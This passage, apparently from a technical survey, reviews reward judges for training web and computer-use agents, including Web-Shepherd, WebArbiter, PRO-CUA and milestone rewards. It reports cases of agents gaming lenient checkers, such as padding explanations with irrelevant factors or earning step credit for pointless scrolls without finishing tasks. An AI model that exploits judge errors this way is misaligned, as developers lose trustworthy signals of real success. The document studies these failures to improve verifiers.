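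In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested a related effect on a very small language model learning single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 problems, their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and the model's accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy was 84.0%. That average is uncertain because results varied widely between runs and the median was slightly below the starting level. But with a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs.

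The effect arises because all the problems share one set of parameters. Each time the checker rejects an answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on other problems too, and each time the checker accepts an answer, the model becomes more likely to give it. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered. They also compared two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

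This result comes from arithmetic rather than computer use, but it suggests which errors to fix first. A judge that accepts unsubmitted forms on every website is probably more harmful to training than one that misreads a single shop's order page, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) includes checks against this kind of exploitation in its verifier for agents that call the tools of simulated phone apps instead of operating screens. On 450 labeled runs, the verifier had 99% precision, compared with 53% for a language-model judge alone.

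### Imperfect judges that did little harm

Some flawed rewards do little damage to training. Li, Pandey and Chen cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which up to 20% noise in the rewards lowered performance by less than one point.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested several kinds of error on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, and it earned more for naming the factors that really decided the outcome. Its true score was 0.731 before this training. These are some of the scores after 150 training steps; where there are two, they come from separate runs:

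| Source of the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Checker with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| 5% random noise on each factor | 0.821 |
| 15% random noise on each factor | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checker that ignores irrelevant extra factors | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, although it initially scored the explanations too high, averaging 0.884. It mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training compares scores within a group, so scoring every explanation too high by the same amount makes no difference.

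The last checker in the table was also too generous, but in a way the model could exploit. It did not penalize irrelevant factors, so the model learned to list nearly everything. One explanation named eight factors when only three mattered. In one of the two runs, the checker's score on test cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, the damage was smaller but always in the same direction.

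The good result for the language-model judge is weak evidence about judges of computer use. It comes from a single training run, and the judge only had to identify which factors an explanation mentioned, which is much easier than deciding from screenshots whether an order went through. Lenient mistakes are also less likely to be harmless when the verdict is only success or failure. If every attempt in a group failed and the judge accepts one, it ranks that attempt above the others.

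Random errors at a 15% noise level did harm here too. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics problems in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The case for precision is therefore strongest when the judge's errors are repeatable and the agent can learn to trigger them.

### What training records can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, detect false successes from the training data, for example by watching for an unusual rise in reward.

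Their argument compares two possible situations in which the judge gives the same verdicts. In the first, every run the judge accepts is a real success, while in the second, some of them are failures. The agent gets the same rewards in both, so it goes through the same updates and produces the same kinds of runs. The records therefore have the same statistical distribution, and no monitor that uses only those records can tell the two situations apart.

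Even when we know that some accepted runs are failures, we can't tell from the records which ones. Moya and colleagues also prove that no automatic correction based only on these records can guarantee fewer false successes without also reducing real ones. If either of two kinds of accepted run could be the false one, a correction that suppresses one kind will suppress real successes whenever the other kind is false.

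The proofs assume a fixed judge that never rejects a real success, and they count any new information about correctness as coming from outside the record. The experiments use simple decision problems and a language model, not computer-use agents. No one can find false successes from the original judge's verdicts alone, but a person or a better judge can still reread a saved run and recognize an unsubmitted form.

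Outside labels do help. In the language-model experiment, correctness fell as the reward rose, but it improved once Moya and colleagues added true labels for some accepted answers and used them to correct the updates. A developer can also use such labels to measure precision without changing the updates. If 64% of accepted runs are real successes, a random sample of 100 accepted runs will usually give an estimate within about 10 percentage points of the true figure. New samples during training could reveal a growing false-positive rate that the original validation test would miss.

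## Scoring each step of a web task: Web-Shepherd

A verdict on a whole run gives little information about its individual steps. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the run. The agent will fail about 60% of the time, but a failed run will contain only 1.5 wrong steps on average, so the verdict "failure" will also cover 28.5 correct ones. For this reason, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of ten self-hosted websites, measures both whether an agent succeeds and how well it explores, acts and gathers information.

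A verdict at the end of a task also comes too late to prevent a mistake. A model can write eight solutions to a math problem and submit the best one, but an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may buy eight nonrefundable tickets. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue for a process reward model, a judge that scores each action before the agent takes it.

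### From a checklist to a score

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist from the instruction and the starting page's URL. Each item is a subgoal, such as filtering the search results, rather than a single click, so the agent can usually set the filters in any order. Most tasks get three to five items.

The agent then proposes an action and gives its reasoning. Web-Shepherd reads the proposal along with the instruction, the checklist, the earlier steps and the page's accessibility tree. It writes a paragraph of feedback and marks each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". It has to predict what the action will do, because the agent hasn't taken it yet.

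As with WebRL's judge, the score comes from the probabilities the model gives to these words. For a checklist of L items, it is

r = (1/L) · Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 · P(In Progress)]

where the sum runs over the items. Web-Shepherd normally writes five responses and averages their scores.

Suppose a user wants a blue cotton shirt in size M in the cart. The checklist has three items: search for shirts, filter the results by color, material and size, and add a matching shirt to the cart. The agent has searched and selected blue, and is now considering two actions, selecting size M or sorting the shirts by price. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

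| Checklist item | Select size M: Yes / In Progress | Score | Sort by price: Yes / In Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shirts | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Filter the results | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Add a matching shirt | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.52 | | 0.46 |

The most likely marks are the same for both actions (Yes, In Progress, No), so the marks alone would tie them at 0.5, but the probabilities give the size filter a higher score. With one response per action, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd ranked the right action first at every step in 14.8% of test tasks using the marks and in 48.2% using the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities over five responses raised the latter figure to 63.7%.

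### Learning from demonstrations

To train the judge, Kim and colleagues had people write tasks for 50 websites and demonstrate how to do them. After discarding 15% of the data, they had 851 tasks with 9,473 demonstrated actions. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task, using the demonstration as a guide.

Several models then proposed other actions for the same pages. A set of rules removed most of the proposals that were just as good as the demonstrated action, such as typing straight into a search box without clicking on it first. That left 30,960 rejected actions. Pairing each one with the demonstrated action gives about 31,000 preference pairs. The 40,000 pairs mentioned in the paper's abstract is roughly the number of chosen and rejected actions combined.

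The judge may have learned from this data to recognize hindsight as well as good actions, because it also reads the reasoning given for each action. The demonstrators didn't record their reasons, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the reasoning for each demonstrated action afterward, from input that included a screenshot of the result. Nobody had carried out the rejected actions, so the reasoning for those was written without knowledge of the result.

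### One preferred action among five

Kim and colleagues also built WebRewardBench to test how well judges score single steps. It has 776 steps from 220 tasks. WebArena supplies 69 of the steps, and the rest come from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people demonstrated on real websites. At each step, the judge scores the demonstrated action and four rejected ones.

The benchmark uses three measures. Step accuracy is the share of steps at which the demonstrated action gets the highest score, and trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which this happens at every step. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point when the demonstrated action ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third and so on, then averages these over all steps. A judge that ranked the actions at random would get 20% on step accuracy and about 46% on mean reciprocal rank.

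These are the results on the WebArena steps. Judges with a checklist received a reference version instead of writing their own.

| Judge | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 34.4% | 5.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 60.0% | 39.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, with checklist | 69.7% | 53.6% | 15% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 91.1% | 85.5% | 60% |
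| Web-Shepherd 8B | 97.8% | 95.7% | 85% |

The paper compares Web-Shepherd's 85% with 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini had no checklist in that test and reached 15% when given one. The percentages imply about 20 tasks, so the fairer comparison is 17 tasks against three. The tasks are also short, at about 3.5 steps each. If the 8B judge had the same accuracy per step on 30-step tasks, and its errors were independent, it would rank every demonstrated action first in only 27% of them.

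GPT-4o-mini scores 5.8%, well below chance. Without a checklist, it rates each action from 1 to 5, which may produce many ties. It is also one of the three models that supplied the rejected actions, so it may have favored its own.

On the Mind2Web steps, the 8B judge's trajectory accuracy ranged from 51% to 61% across task groups. It fell to between 38% and 50% when the judge had to write its own checklists, as it would in real use.

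Kim and colleagues estimate that the 3B Web-Shepherd judge costs $4.67 per 1,000 instances on a rented processor, compared with $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini. This estimate of a tenfold saving may be too high. An instance averages 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens. At GPT-4o-mini's launch prices of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, 1,000 instances would cost about $13, nearly three times as much as with Web-Shepherd.

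### Choosing actions without training the agent

A judge can improve an agent's performance by scoring its proposed actions, without any training of the agent. At each page of a WebArena-Lite task, Kim and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the agent and kept the five most frequent actions. The judge scored these five, and the browser carried out the one with the highest score. At the end of the task, WebArena-Lite's checkers tested whether the agent had completed it.

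| Judge choosing the action | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% | 39.4% |

With the 8B judge, the GPT-4o-mini agent solved 18 more of the 165 tasks than it did alone, a gain of 10.9 points. The abstract gives this as the gain over using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but that gain was 10.3 points. It also reports the 10.9-point gain together with the tenfold saving, which applies to the smaller 3B judge.

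An agent can do worse with a poor judge than with none. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own actions without a checklist, its success rate fell by nearly eight points. Even with a checklist, it made the GPT-4o agent worse. The number of rejected actions in Web-Shepherd's training data also mattered. With one rejected action for each demonstrated one, the judge raised the agent's success rate to only 24.8%, compared with 32.1% when there were four.

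The agent's parameters don't change in any of this, so it isn't reinforcement learning, and without the judge the agent performs exactly as it did before. A wrong score may ruin one run, but it can't change how the agent behaves in later ones. Choosing among five proposals also gives the agent far less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than thousands of training updates would.

Kim and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work but offer some evidence that it might succeed. The more Web-Shepherd's score rose at the final step compared with earlier steps, the more likely the agent was to have succeeded. GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no clear relation to success. However, these runs came from an agent that had never trained on the scores. An agent that did could exploit the formula, because a finished item earns credit again at every later step. In the shirt example, it could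 complete the search and then collect about a third of a point for each unnecessary scroll. This does no harm when the judge compares actions on the same page, since they all get the same credit, but it would matter when researchers use step scores to update the agent, as some later projects do.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) used the same checklist formula with GPT-4o as the judge, but let the agent return to earlier pages and try a different action. To make that safe, it postpones actions that may permanently change a site's data, such as submitting a form. On 155 of WebArena-Lite's tasks, a GPT-4o agent solved 47.7% with a simple setup and 60.0% with the full system.

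The checklist judge doesn't seem to account for much of that improvement by itself. When Dihan and colleagues moved from one proposed action per step to several, the success rate fell from 53.5% to 52.9%. The largest gain, about seven points, came from action-selection rules that weigh the judge's score against risks such as permanent changes to the site. Filtering out invalid actions added another 4.5 points. Their simple agent also did better than the agent guided by Web-Shepherd, though both use GPT-4o, so the rest of the setup can matter as much as the judge.

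### WebArbiter's comparison of two actions

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that checklist judges match actions against a template. Such a judge may score an action wrongly if the site's layout changes or if the action only looks like the next item on the list.

WebArbiter, an alternative to Web-Shepherd, compares two proposed actions and names the better one, without using a checklist or giving a score. It receives the instruction, the page, the earlier steps and the two actions with the agent's reasoning. It then summarizes the situation, writes criteria for this particular decision and judges the actions against them. To choose among five actions, it runs a knockout tournament of four comparisons.

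Each criterion, which Zhang and colleagues call a principle, has a weight. In one example, moving toward the goal counts for 45%, referring to the right page element for 25% and efficiency for 20%. The weights add up to 90% in that example and 110% in another, so they are apparently part of the written argument and not used in a calculation.

WebArbiter trains a judge on Web-Shepherd's data in two stages. First, OpenAI's o3 writes criteria and reasoning for 10,000 pairs of actions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to reproduce them. In the second stage, the model writes its own judgments of the remaining pairs. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the demonstrated action and −1 for choosing the other, and GRPO updates it. This reinforcement learning trains the judge, not the agent. The second stage can correct o3's biases because the reward depends on the demonstration, but a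 correct choice receives a reward of 1 even when the reasoning behind it is bad.

To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench, which has 1,150 steps. Each step has one preferred action and four rejected ones, the same format as WebRewardBench, but WebPRMBench adds steps from successful runs in AgentRewardBench. The table shows how often different versions of the model chose the right action over all four others, averaged over four sources of tasks.

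| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Stage 1 only | 60.3% |
| Stage 2 only | 48.3% |
| Stage 2 only, with criteria | 58.8% |
| Both stages, without criteria | 55.2% |
| Both stages, with criteria | 74.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to do well on familiar sites. The training data came from Mind2Web's websites, and accuracy rose from 39% to 86% on the Mind2Web steps but fell from 43% to 36% on WebArena. Writing criteria first made the training transfer better to other sites.

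### The two judges compared

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

WebArbiter beats Web-Shepherd on every part of this benchmark and leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points on average. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) points out that the Mind2Web part overlaps with the training data. On the other three parts, WebArbiter's average lead over GPT-5 is only about three points.

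Web-Shepherd's results are harder to explain. It chose the right action on 94% of the 69 WebArena steps in WebRewardBench, even with its own checklists, but on only 44% of the 201 WebArena steps here. GPT-4o-mini did better on these steps than on the earlier ones, so they don't seem to be harder in general. Web-Shepherd's Mind2Web accuracy in the new test is close to the roughly 77% it originally achieved with its own checklists, so the new test doesn't seem to have run it badly either.

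The reason could be that Web-Shepherd learned to look for signs that the reasoning was written in hindsight. In WebRewardBench, as in Web-Shepherd's training data, a model wrote the reasoning for the preferred actions after those actions were known. The steps added in WebPRMBench come from agents' runs, presumably with the agents' original reasoning in most cases. Web-Shepherd would therefore lose that clue on the new WebArena steps but keep it on Mind2Web. Neither paper tests this explanation. The experiments on choosing actions avoid the problem because all the proposals come from the same agent before it acts.

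WebArbiter's lead is much smaller in those experiments. Zhang and colleagues report average success rates by site, but their figures imply these totals:

| Judge choosing the action | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 57 of 165 (34.5%) | 65 of 165 (39.4%) |
| WebArbiter 7B | 63 of 155 (40.6%) | 72 of 155 (46.5%) |

WebArbiter takes Web-Shepherd's results from the original paper and tests its own model on ten fewer tasks. Even if Web-Shepherd had failed all ten of the omitted tasks, WebArbiter would still be ahead by six tasks with one agent and seven with the other.

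Differences in setup might account for a lead of that size. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the GPT-4o agent solved 26.7% of tasks in the Web-Shepherd paper and about 32% in the WebArbiter paper, although the judges' prompts may also have differed. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, a judge trained by WebArbiter's method from a newer 9-billion-parameter model, apparently on 10,000 examples, brought the two agents to 32.9% and 38.2%, below Web-Shepherd's 34.3% and 40.7% when averaged by site in the same way. Testing WebArbiter's advantage in real use would therefore require both judges to guide the same agent on the same tasks.

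### When there are several routes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their objection to checklists with a task on GitLab, WebArena's code-hosting site. The agent has to create a milestone and can click either "Project information" or "Issues", where GitLab keeps milestones. The second item on Web-Shepherd's checklist is to locate the milestone option in "Project information", so Web-Shepherd marks that detour "In Progress" and the direct route "No". WebArbiter assesses what each click is likely to achieve and selects "Issues".

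In the other example, the agent must find a particular merge request (a proposal to add code to a project) and check for a reply. When the agent proposes opening an unrelated merge request, Web-Shepherd still gives a "Yes" for reviewing the right one. WebArbiter instead picks the action that uses the search box first.

The milestone mistake comes more from how one checklist item was worded than from using a checklist. An item that required a milestone with the right dates, without saying where to create it, would have allowed either route. Kim and colleagues designed their checklists to describe progress instead of exact steps, but the model doesn't always write them that way. The researchers list invented items, such as using a filter the site doesn't have, among the judge's three most frequent sources of error.

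A person can catch errors like these before the run starts because the checklist is only a few lines long. Someone who knows GitLab could quickly correct the milestone item. During the run, the marks also show which subgoal the agent has reached and where it got stuck. WebArbiter writes its criteria only after the agent has proposed its actions, and they can change at every step, so nobody can review them before the run. With five proposals per step, a 30-step run would produce 120 written comparisons. WebArbiter also has to pick one action even if both are bad, whereas a checklist judge can give every proposal a low score.

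Web-Shepherd's checklist seems to work about as well as WebArbiter on tasks with a standard sequence of steps. On WebArena's store-administration site, GPT-4o-mini solved 16 of the 35 tasks with Web-Shepherd and 15 with WebArbiter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the site's predictable procedures.

WebArbiter's written reasons don't always prevent obvious mistakes. When a user asked to see a to-do list, it preferred hovering over the link to clicking it because hovering seemed safer, but hovering did nothing. In another task, the agent tried to click "Set status" but gave the wrong element number. One of WebArbiter's criteria was to check that number, but it accepted the action anyway because the agent's reasoning fit the task.

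Predicting what each action will do might prevent the first kind of mistake. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes a judge that uses a predicted next page to help rank actions. It learned only from labels of the right action, without written reasons or reinforcement learning, yet on WebPRMBench it beat Web-Shepherd and came close to WebArbiter.

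## Step scores inside reinforcement learning: PRO-CUA

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter guide an agent without training it. Training the agent with step scores can let it work without a judge later, but wrong scores also have lasting effects.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains web agents by reinforcement learning, using a judge's verdict on each step as the only reward. The update contains no term for whether the whole task succeeded.

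### Judging actions that nobody carries out

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with up to 20 steps per task. At each step, the system saves a state, which consists of the instruction, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest screenshot.

In the second stage, which doesn't use a browser, the agent goes through the saved states and proposes several new actions for each, every one with its own reasoning. The judge marks each proposal correct or incorrect, and GRPO compares the proposals for the same state. The updated agent then returns to the live sites to collect the next batch of states, and the cycle runs for ten rounds. Separating the stages keeps expensive graphics processors from waiting for slow web pages.

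The proposed actions aren't executed, so the judge has to predict what each would do. It receives the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screenshot, with a red mark where the proposed click would land. The prompt tells it to reject an action that misses its target, assumes something that isn't on the screen, repeats earlier work or doesn't advance the task, and to reject any action if a strictly better one exists.

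Suppose the agent proposes eight actions on a page of shirts, and the judge approves the two that select size M. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each approved action gets an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the judge approves six of the eight, each approved action gets 0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. If it approves all eight, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that state. A sensible click can get a positive advantage even if the run it came from later failed, which is impossible when one verdict covers the whole run.

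### Results on live sites

He and colleagues compared this with two methods that learn only from successful runs, filtered behavior cloning and reference matching. Reference matching treats the action from a successful run as the right answer and rewards a new proposal for having the same type, targeting the same page element and containing similar text. All the agents started from Qwen3-VL models. GPT-5 decided whether each test run had succeeded, using the full record and its screenshots.

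| Agent | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| 4B, filtered cloning | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| 4B, reference matching | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8B, before training | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| 8B, filtered cloning | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| 8B, reference matching | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
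| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

PRO-CUA has a clear lead only on WebVoyager, and its practice tasks were derived from that benchmark. On Mind2Web-Live, PRO-CUA's lead over reference matching is five tasks with the smaller agent and four with the larger, out of the 72 tasks implied by the percentages. On Online-Mind2Web, the smaller agent did slightly worse with PRO-CUA than with reference matching.

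These scores aren't comparable with those from OpenWebRL, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model solved 52.6% of WebVoyager tasks before any training. The two projects used different test judges, excluded different sites and gave the agent different information.

In a control experiment that helps explain the lead on WebVoyager, PRO-CUA trained the smaller agent with the judge's verdicts, but only on states from successful runs, the same states that reference matching uses. The agent reached 36.6% to 36.8%, depending on the judge, compared with 34.7% for reference matching, so judging the same states more flexibly added about two points. Most of the further rise to 42.4% probably came from states in failed runs, where reference matching has no right answer to compare with.

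### Step judges are lenient too

In that experiment, the two judges were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-4B, which was also the agent's starting model. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals during training, and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. The agents trained with each judge did equally well. He and colleagues conclude that the method works even with a lenient judge, because GRPO only requires the judge to rate better proposals higher within each group.

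The experiment is a fairly easy test of this, since every state came from a run that had already passed an outcome check. An untrained Qwen judge failed in OpenWebRL, where it judged whole runs and training lasted many more rounds.

Nobody labeled the proposals in PRO-CUA, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-VL-4B was too generous or GPT-5-mini too strict. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing judges on the steps that people labeled for CUARewardBench. The last row shows the paper's own method, adaptive groups.

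| Judge and prompt | Good steps approved | Wrong steps approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenCUA's prompt | 92.3% | 38.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, SEAgent's prompt | 64.8% | 14.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, OpenCUA's prompt | 95.1% | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SEAgent's prompt | 69.8% | 28.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive groups | 87.8% | 26.1% | 81.3% |

Both models are lenient when given the prompt from OpenCUA, an open project for building computer-use agents. GPT-5 approves 38% of the wrong steps and rejects only 8% of the good ones. SEAgent's prompt makes both models stricter, as it did when judges assessed whole runs. Even the most accurate method in the table approves a quarter of the wrong steps.

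CUARewardBench covers only selected steps, while CUAStepBench has human labels for every step of each run. On CUAStepBench, the adaptive-group judge found 57.2% of the mistakes, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were mistakes. The best alternative found a third of the mistakes.

### Credit without finishing

Training on step scores brings back the risk that an agent earns reward without finishing the task. It might open relevant pages, set filters and scroll through results, but never place the order.

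PRO-CUA removes part of the incentive to make runs longer by comparing only actions proposed for the same state. The rewards don't add up over a run, so the agent gains nothing from extra steps. The judge's prompt also counts useless scrolling and repetition as errors. PRO-CUA trains only on runs in which the agent ended the task and gave an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

He and colleagues want the agent to practice on its own mistakes, such as getting stuck on a page, but that last filter removes the runs in which the agent stays stuck until the step limit. No part of the update depends on the final answer being right, so if the judge approves a premature "finished", nothing later corrects it.

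Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, use a judge to score the agent's plan. They train small desktop agents on recorded screens. With each action, the agent writes a list of subtasks and marks those it has completed. The judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, scores this list 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, based on whether it suits the task, matches the screenshots, divides the work sensibly and agrees with earlier steps. If the agent is stuck in a loop, the list should get a low score unless it notes the problem and includes a way out.

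An agent could learn to write excellent plans and still click the wrong button. To limit this, LiteGUI also rewards the action itself, which has to match one of several actions that people verified for that screen. After an earlier stage of training, the 2-billion-parameter agent solved 11.56% of OSWorld tasks. Further training with one accepted action per screen cut this to 6.56%, presumably because it penalized other valid actions. With several accepted actions, the agent reached 11.84%, and adding the plan score brought it to 13.24%.

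The judge agreed with people 90.0% of the time, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell how many of its errors were undeserved high scores. Wu and colleagues describe the plan score as a local substitute for real feedback, because it doesn't use future screens or the task's outcome. In an audit of their larger agent's OSWorld runs, repeated actions still accounted for 35.2% of the failures.

Another way to discourage stalling is to reward only the change in progress. *ProgRM* (2025) describes a model that estimates what share of the task is complete, p, after each step. The reward for step t is

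r = p(t) − p(t − 1)

Suppose the estimates for a shirt order are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. The three steps earn 0.33, 0 and 0.34, with the 0 going to a pointless scroll. An agent that leaves a page and comes back loses credit and then regains it. Without discounting, the rewards for a run add up to the final estimate minus the first, however many steps it took. This avoids the repeated credit in Web-Shepherd's formula.

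To train the estimator, *ProgRM* takes successful runs of the same task and finds the longest sequence of actions they share, in the same order. If that sequence has four actions, a step that matches the third gets a label of 0.75. A step that matches none of the four keeps the previous step's label. Failed runs that completed part of the sequence also get labels this way.

The agents practiced in an Android app for WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and the benchmark's own checks scored them on 150 test tasks. The agent trained on this estimator solved 89 tasks, and one trained on an outcome judge solved 88. A third agent solved 93, but its estimator learned from the benchmark's intermediate rewards. So estimated progress clearly helped only when a program had marked the milestones. It did reduce useless repetition.

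The estimators were much better than the outcome judge at recognizing failure. The outcome judge accepted 33 of 62 failed runs, while the estimator based on shared actions accepted 11 of 61 and the one based on the benchmark's rewards accepted 2 of 57. These totals match the number of tasks each agent failed, so each model apparently judged the agent it had trained. The outcome judge and the shared-action estimator both sometimes gave a high score to an agent that clicked thumbs-down on an article when the task was to click thumbs-up. Such an action looks like progress because it closely resembles the right one and comes at the right point in the run.

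### Milestones from runs that passed a check

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the programmatic checker and uses step scores only to supplement it. Its method, ADMIRE, trains phone agents on AndroidWorld. When a run passes, GPT-4o turns it into a short list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If a later success takes a better route, GPT-4o revises the list to match.

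Another small language model then compares a description of each action with the next milestone. If the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the two texts is above 0.75, where 1 means they point in the same direction, the milestone counts as reached and the agent moves on to the next. The agent can't skip milestones or get credit for the same one twice. The comparison uses words rather than screenshots, so a description that misstates what happened could still earn credit. The small model judged 81.3% of 500 labeled pairs correctly and took 11 seconds. GPT-4o judged 85.4% correctly but took 780 seconds.

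Successful and failed runs receive different credit:

- In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn a bonus, equal to their similarity score.
- In a failed run, every step earns k/K, where k is the number of milestones reached and K the total. Steps that reach a milestone earn half their similarity score on top.

The training reward is the checker's verdict of 1 or 0, plus 0.3 times this credit, minus a penalty for malformed actions. The 0.3 multiplier shrinks by 1% per epoch. At the start of training, if a failed run reaches two of four milestones, an ordinary step receives 0.15 and a milestone step with a similarity of 0.8 receives 0.27. In a successful run, an ordinary step receives 1 and the same milestone step receives 1.24. GRPO then compares all the steps from all the runs of a task.

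With these settings, partial credit can never outweigh success. If the verdict counts in full, a step in a failed run can earn at most 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45, even if the run reached every milestone. With a multiplier above two-thirds, the best steps of a failed run could earn more than an ordinary step in a successful one. At 0.9, they could earn 1.35. Zheng and colleagues found that performance held up well for multipliers between 0.3 and 0.75 but declined at 0.9, and they suspect that the intermediate rewards had begun to overshadow the goal.

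ADMIRE also gives no milestone credit on a task until some run has passed the task's checker. This keeps the agent from pursuing milestones that don't lead to a solution, but the method can't help with a task the agent never solves.

| Source of the reward | 3B agent, AndroidWorld | 7B agent, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Checker only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| With GPT-4o scoring each step | 27.5% | 36.2% |
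| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

ADMIRE beats the checker alone by about five tasks at each agent size. The larger agent did worse with GPT-4o's step scores than with the checker alone, and the scores more than doubled the time per epoch. Milestones written once by people did nearly as well as the adaptive ones, at 41.4% for the larger agent.

Zheng and colleagues emphasize the results on AndroidWorld's hard tasks, where the larger agent scored 19.0% with ADMIRE, 14.3% before training and 9.5% with only the checker. Those are four, three and two tasks out of 21, too few to show that milestones help most on long tasks.

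In PRO-CUA's ablation tests, removing the credit for every step of a failed run caused the largest drop in performance. This credit is also the least precise part of the design. If all eight runs of a task fail and one gets further than the rest, all of its steps can get a positive advantage, including the mistake that made it fail.

### Adding step scores to the advantage

Shang and colleagues object that scoring against a fixed list of milestones gives no credit for a valid route that isn't on the list. Their judge instead divides each finished run into stretches, one for each subgoal the agent pursued, such as opening a file or changing a chart. These stretches are the "adaptive groups" in the paper's title and are unrelated to the groups of runs in GRPO.

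Qwen3.6-27B does all the judging. It first divides the run into subgoals using only the instruction and the agent's text, then works out what each subgoal should achieve. Next, it labels every action in a subgoal for how well the agent carried it out and how much the action contributed. It has the later screenshots from the same subgoal, so it can judge an action by what followed, whereas PRO-CUA's judge has to predict what will follow. Finally, it rates each subgoal's contribution to the task and revises the ratings after reviewing the whole run.

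A fixed table turns the labels into scores between 0 and 1, and a step's reward is the action's score multiplied by its subgoal's score. If the agent efficiently completes a useful action (0.8) within a subgoal that turns out to be redundant (0.2), the reward is only 0.16. The agent therefore gets little reward for efficient actions that don't serve the task. When Shang and colleagues added the two scores with equal weight instead of multiplying them, the share of wrong steps that the judge approved rose from 26.1% to 46.5%.

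The training keeps the ordinary outcome advantage and adds a second one for the step:

A = A(outcome) + 0.5 · A(step)

The second term compares a step's reward with the rewards of all steps in all runs of the same task, using their mean and standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight runs succeed, and the step rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A step that earns 0.8 has a step advantage of 1.33, and one that earns 0 has −1.33. The totals are:

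| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Useful step (0.8) | 2.40 | 0.09 |
| Useless step (0) | 1.07 | −1.24 |

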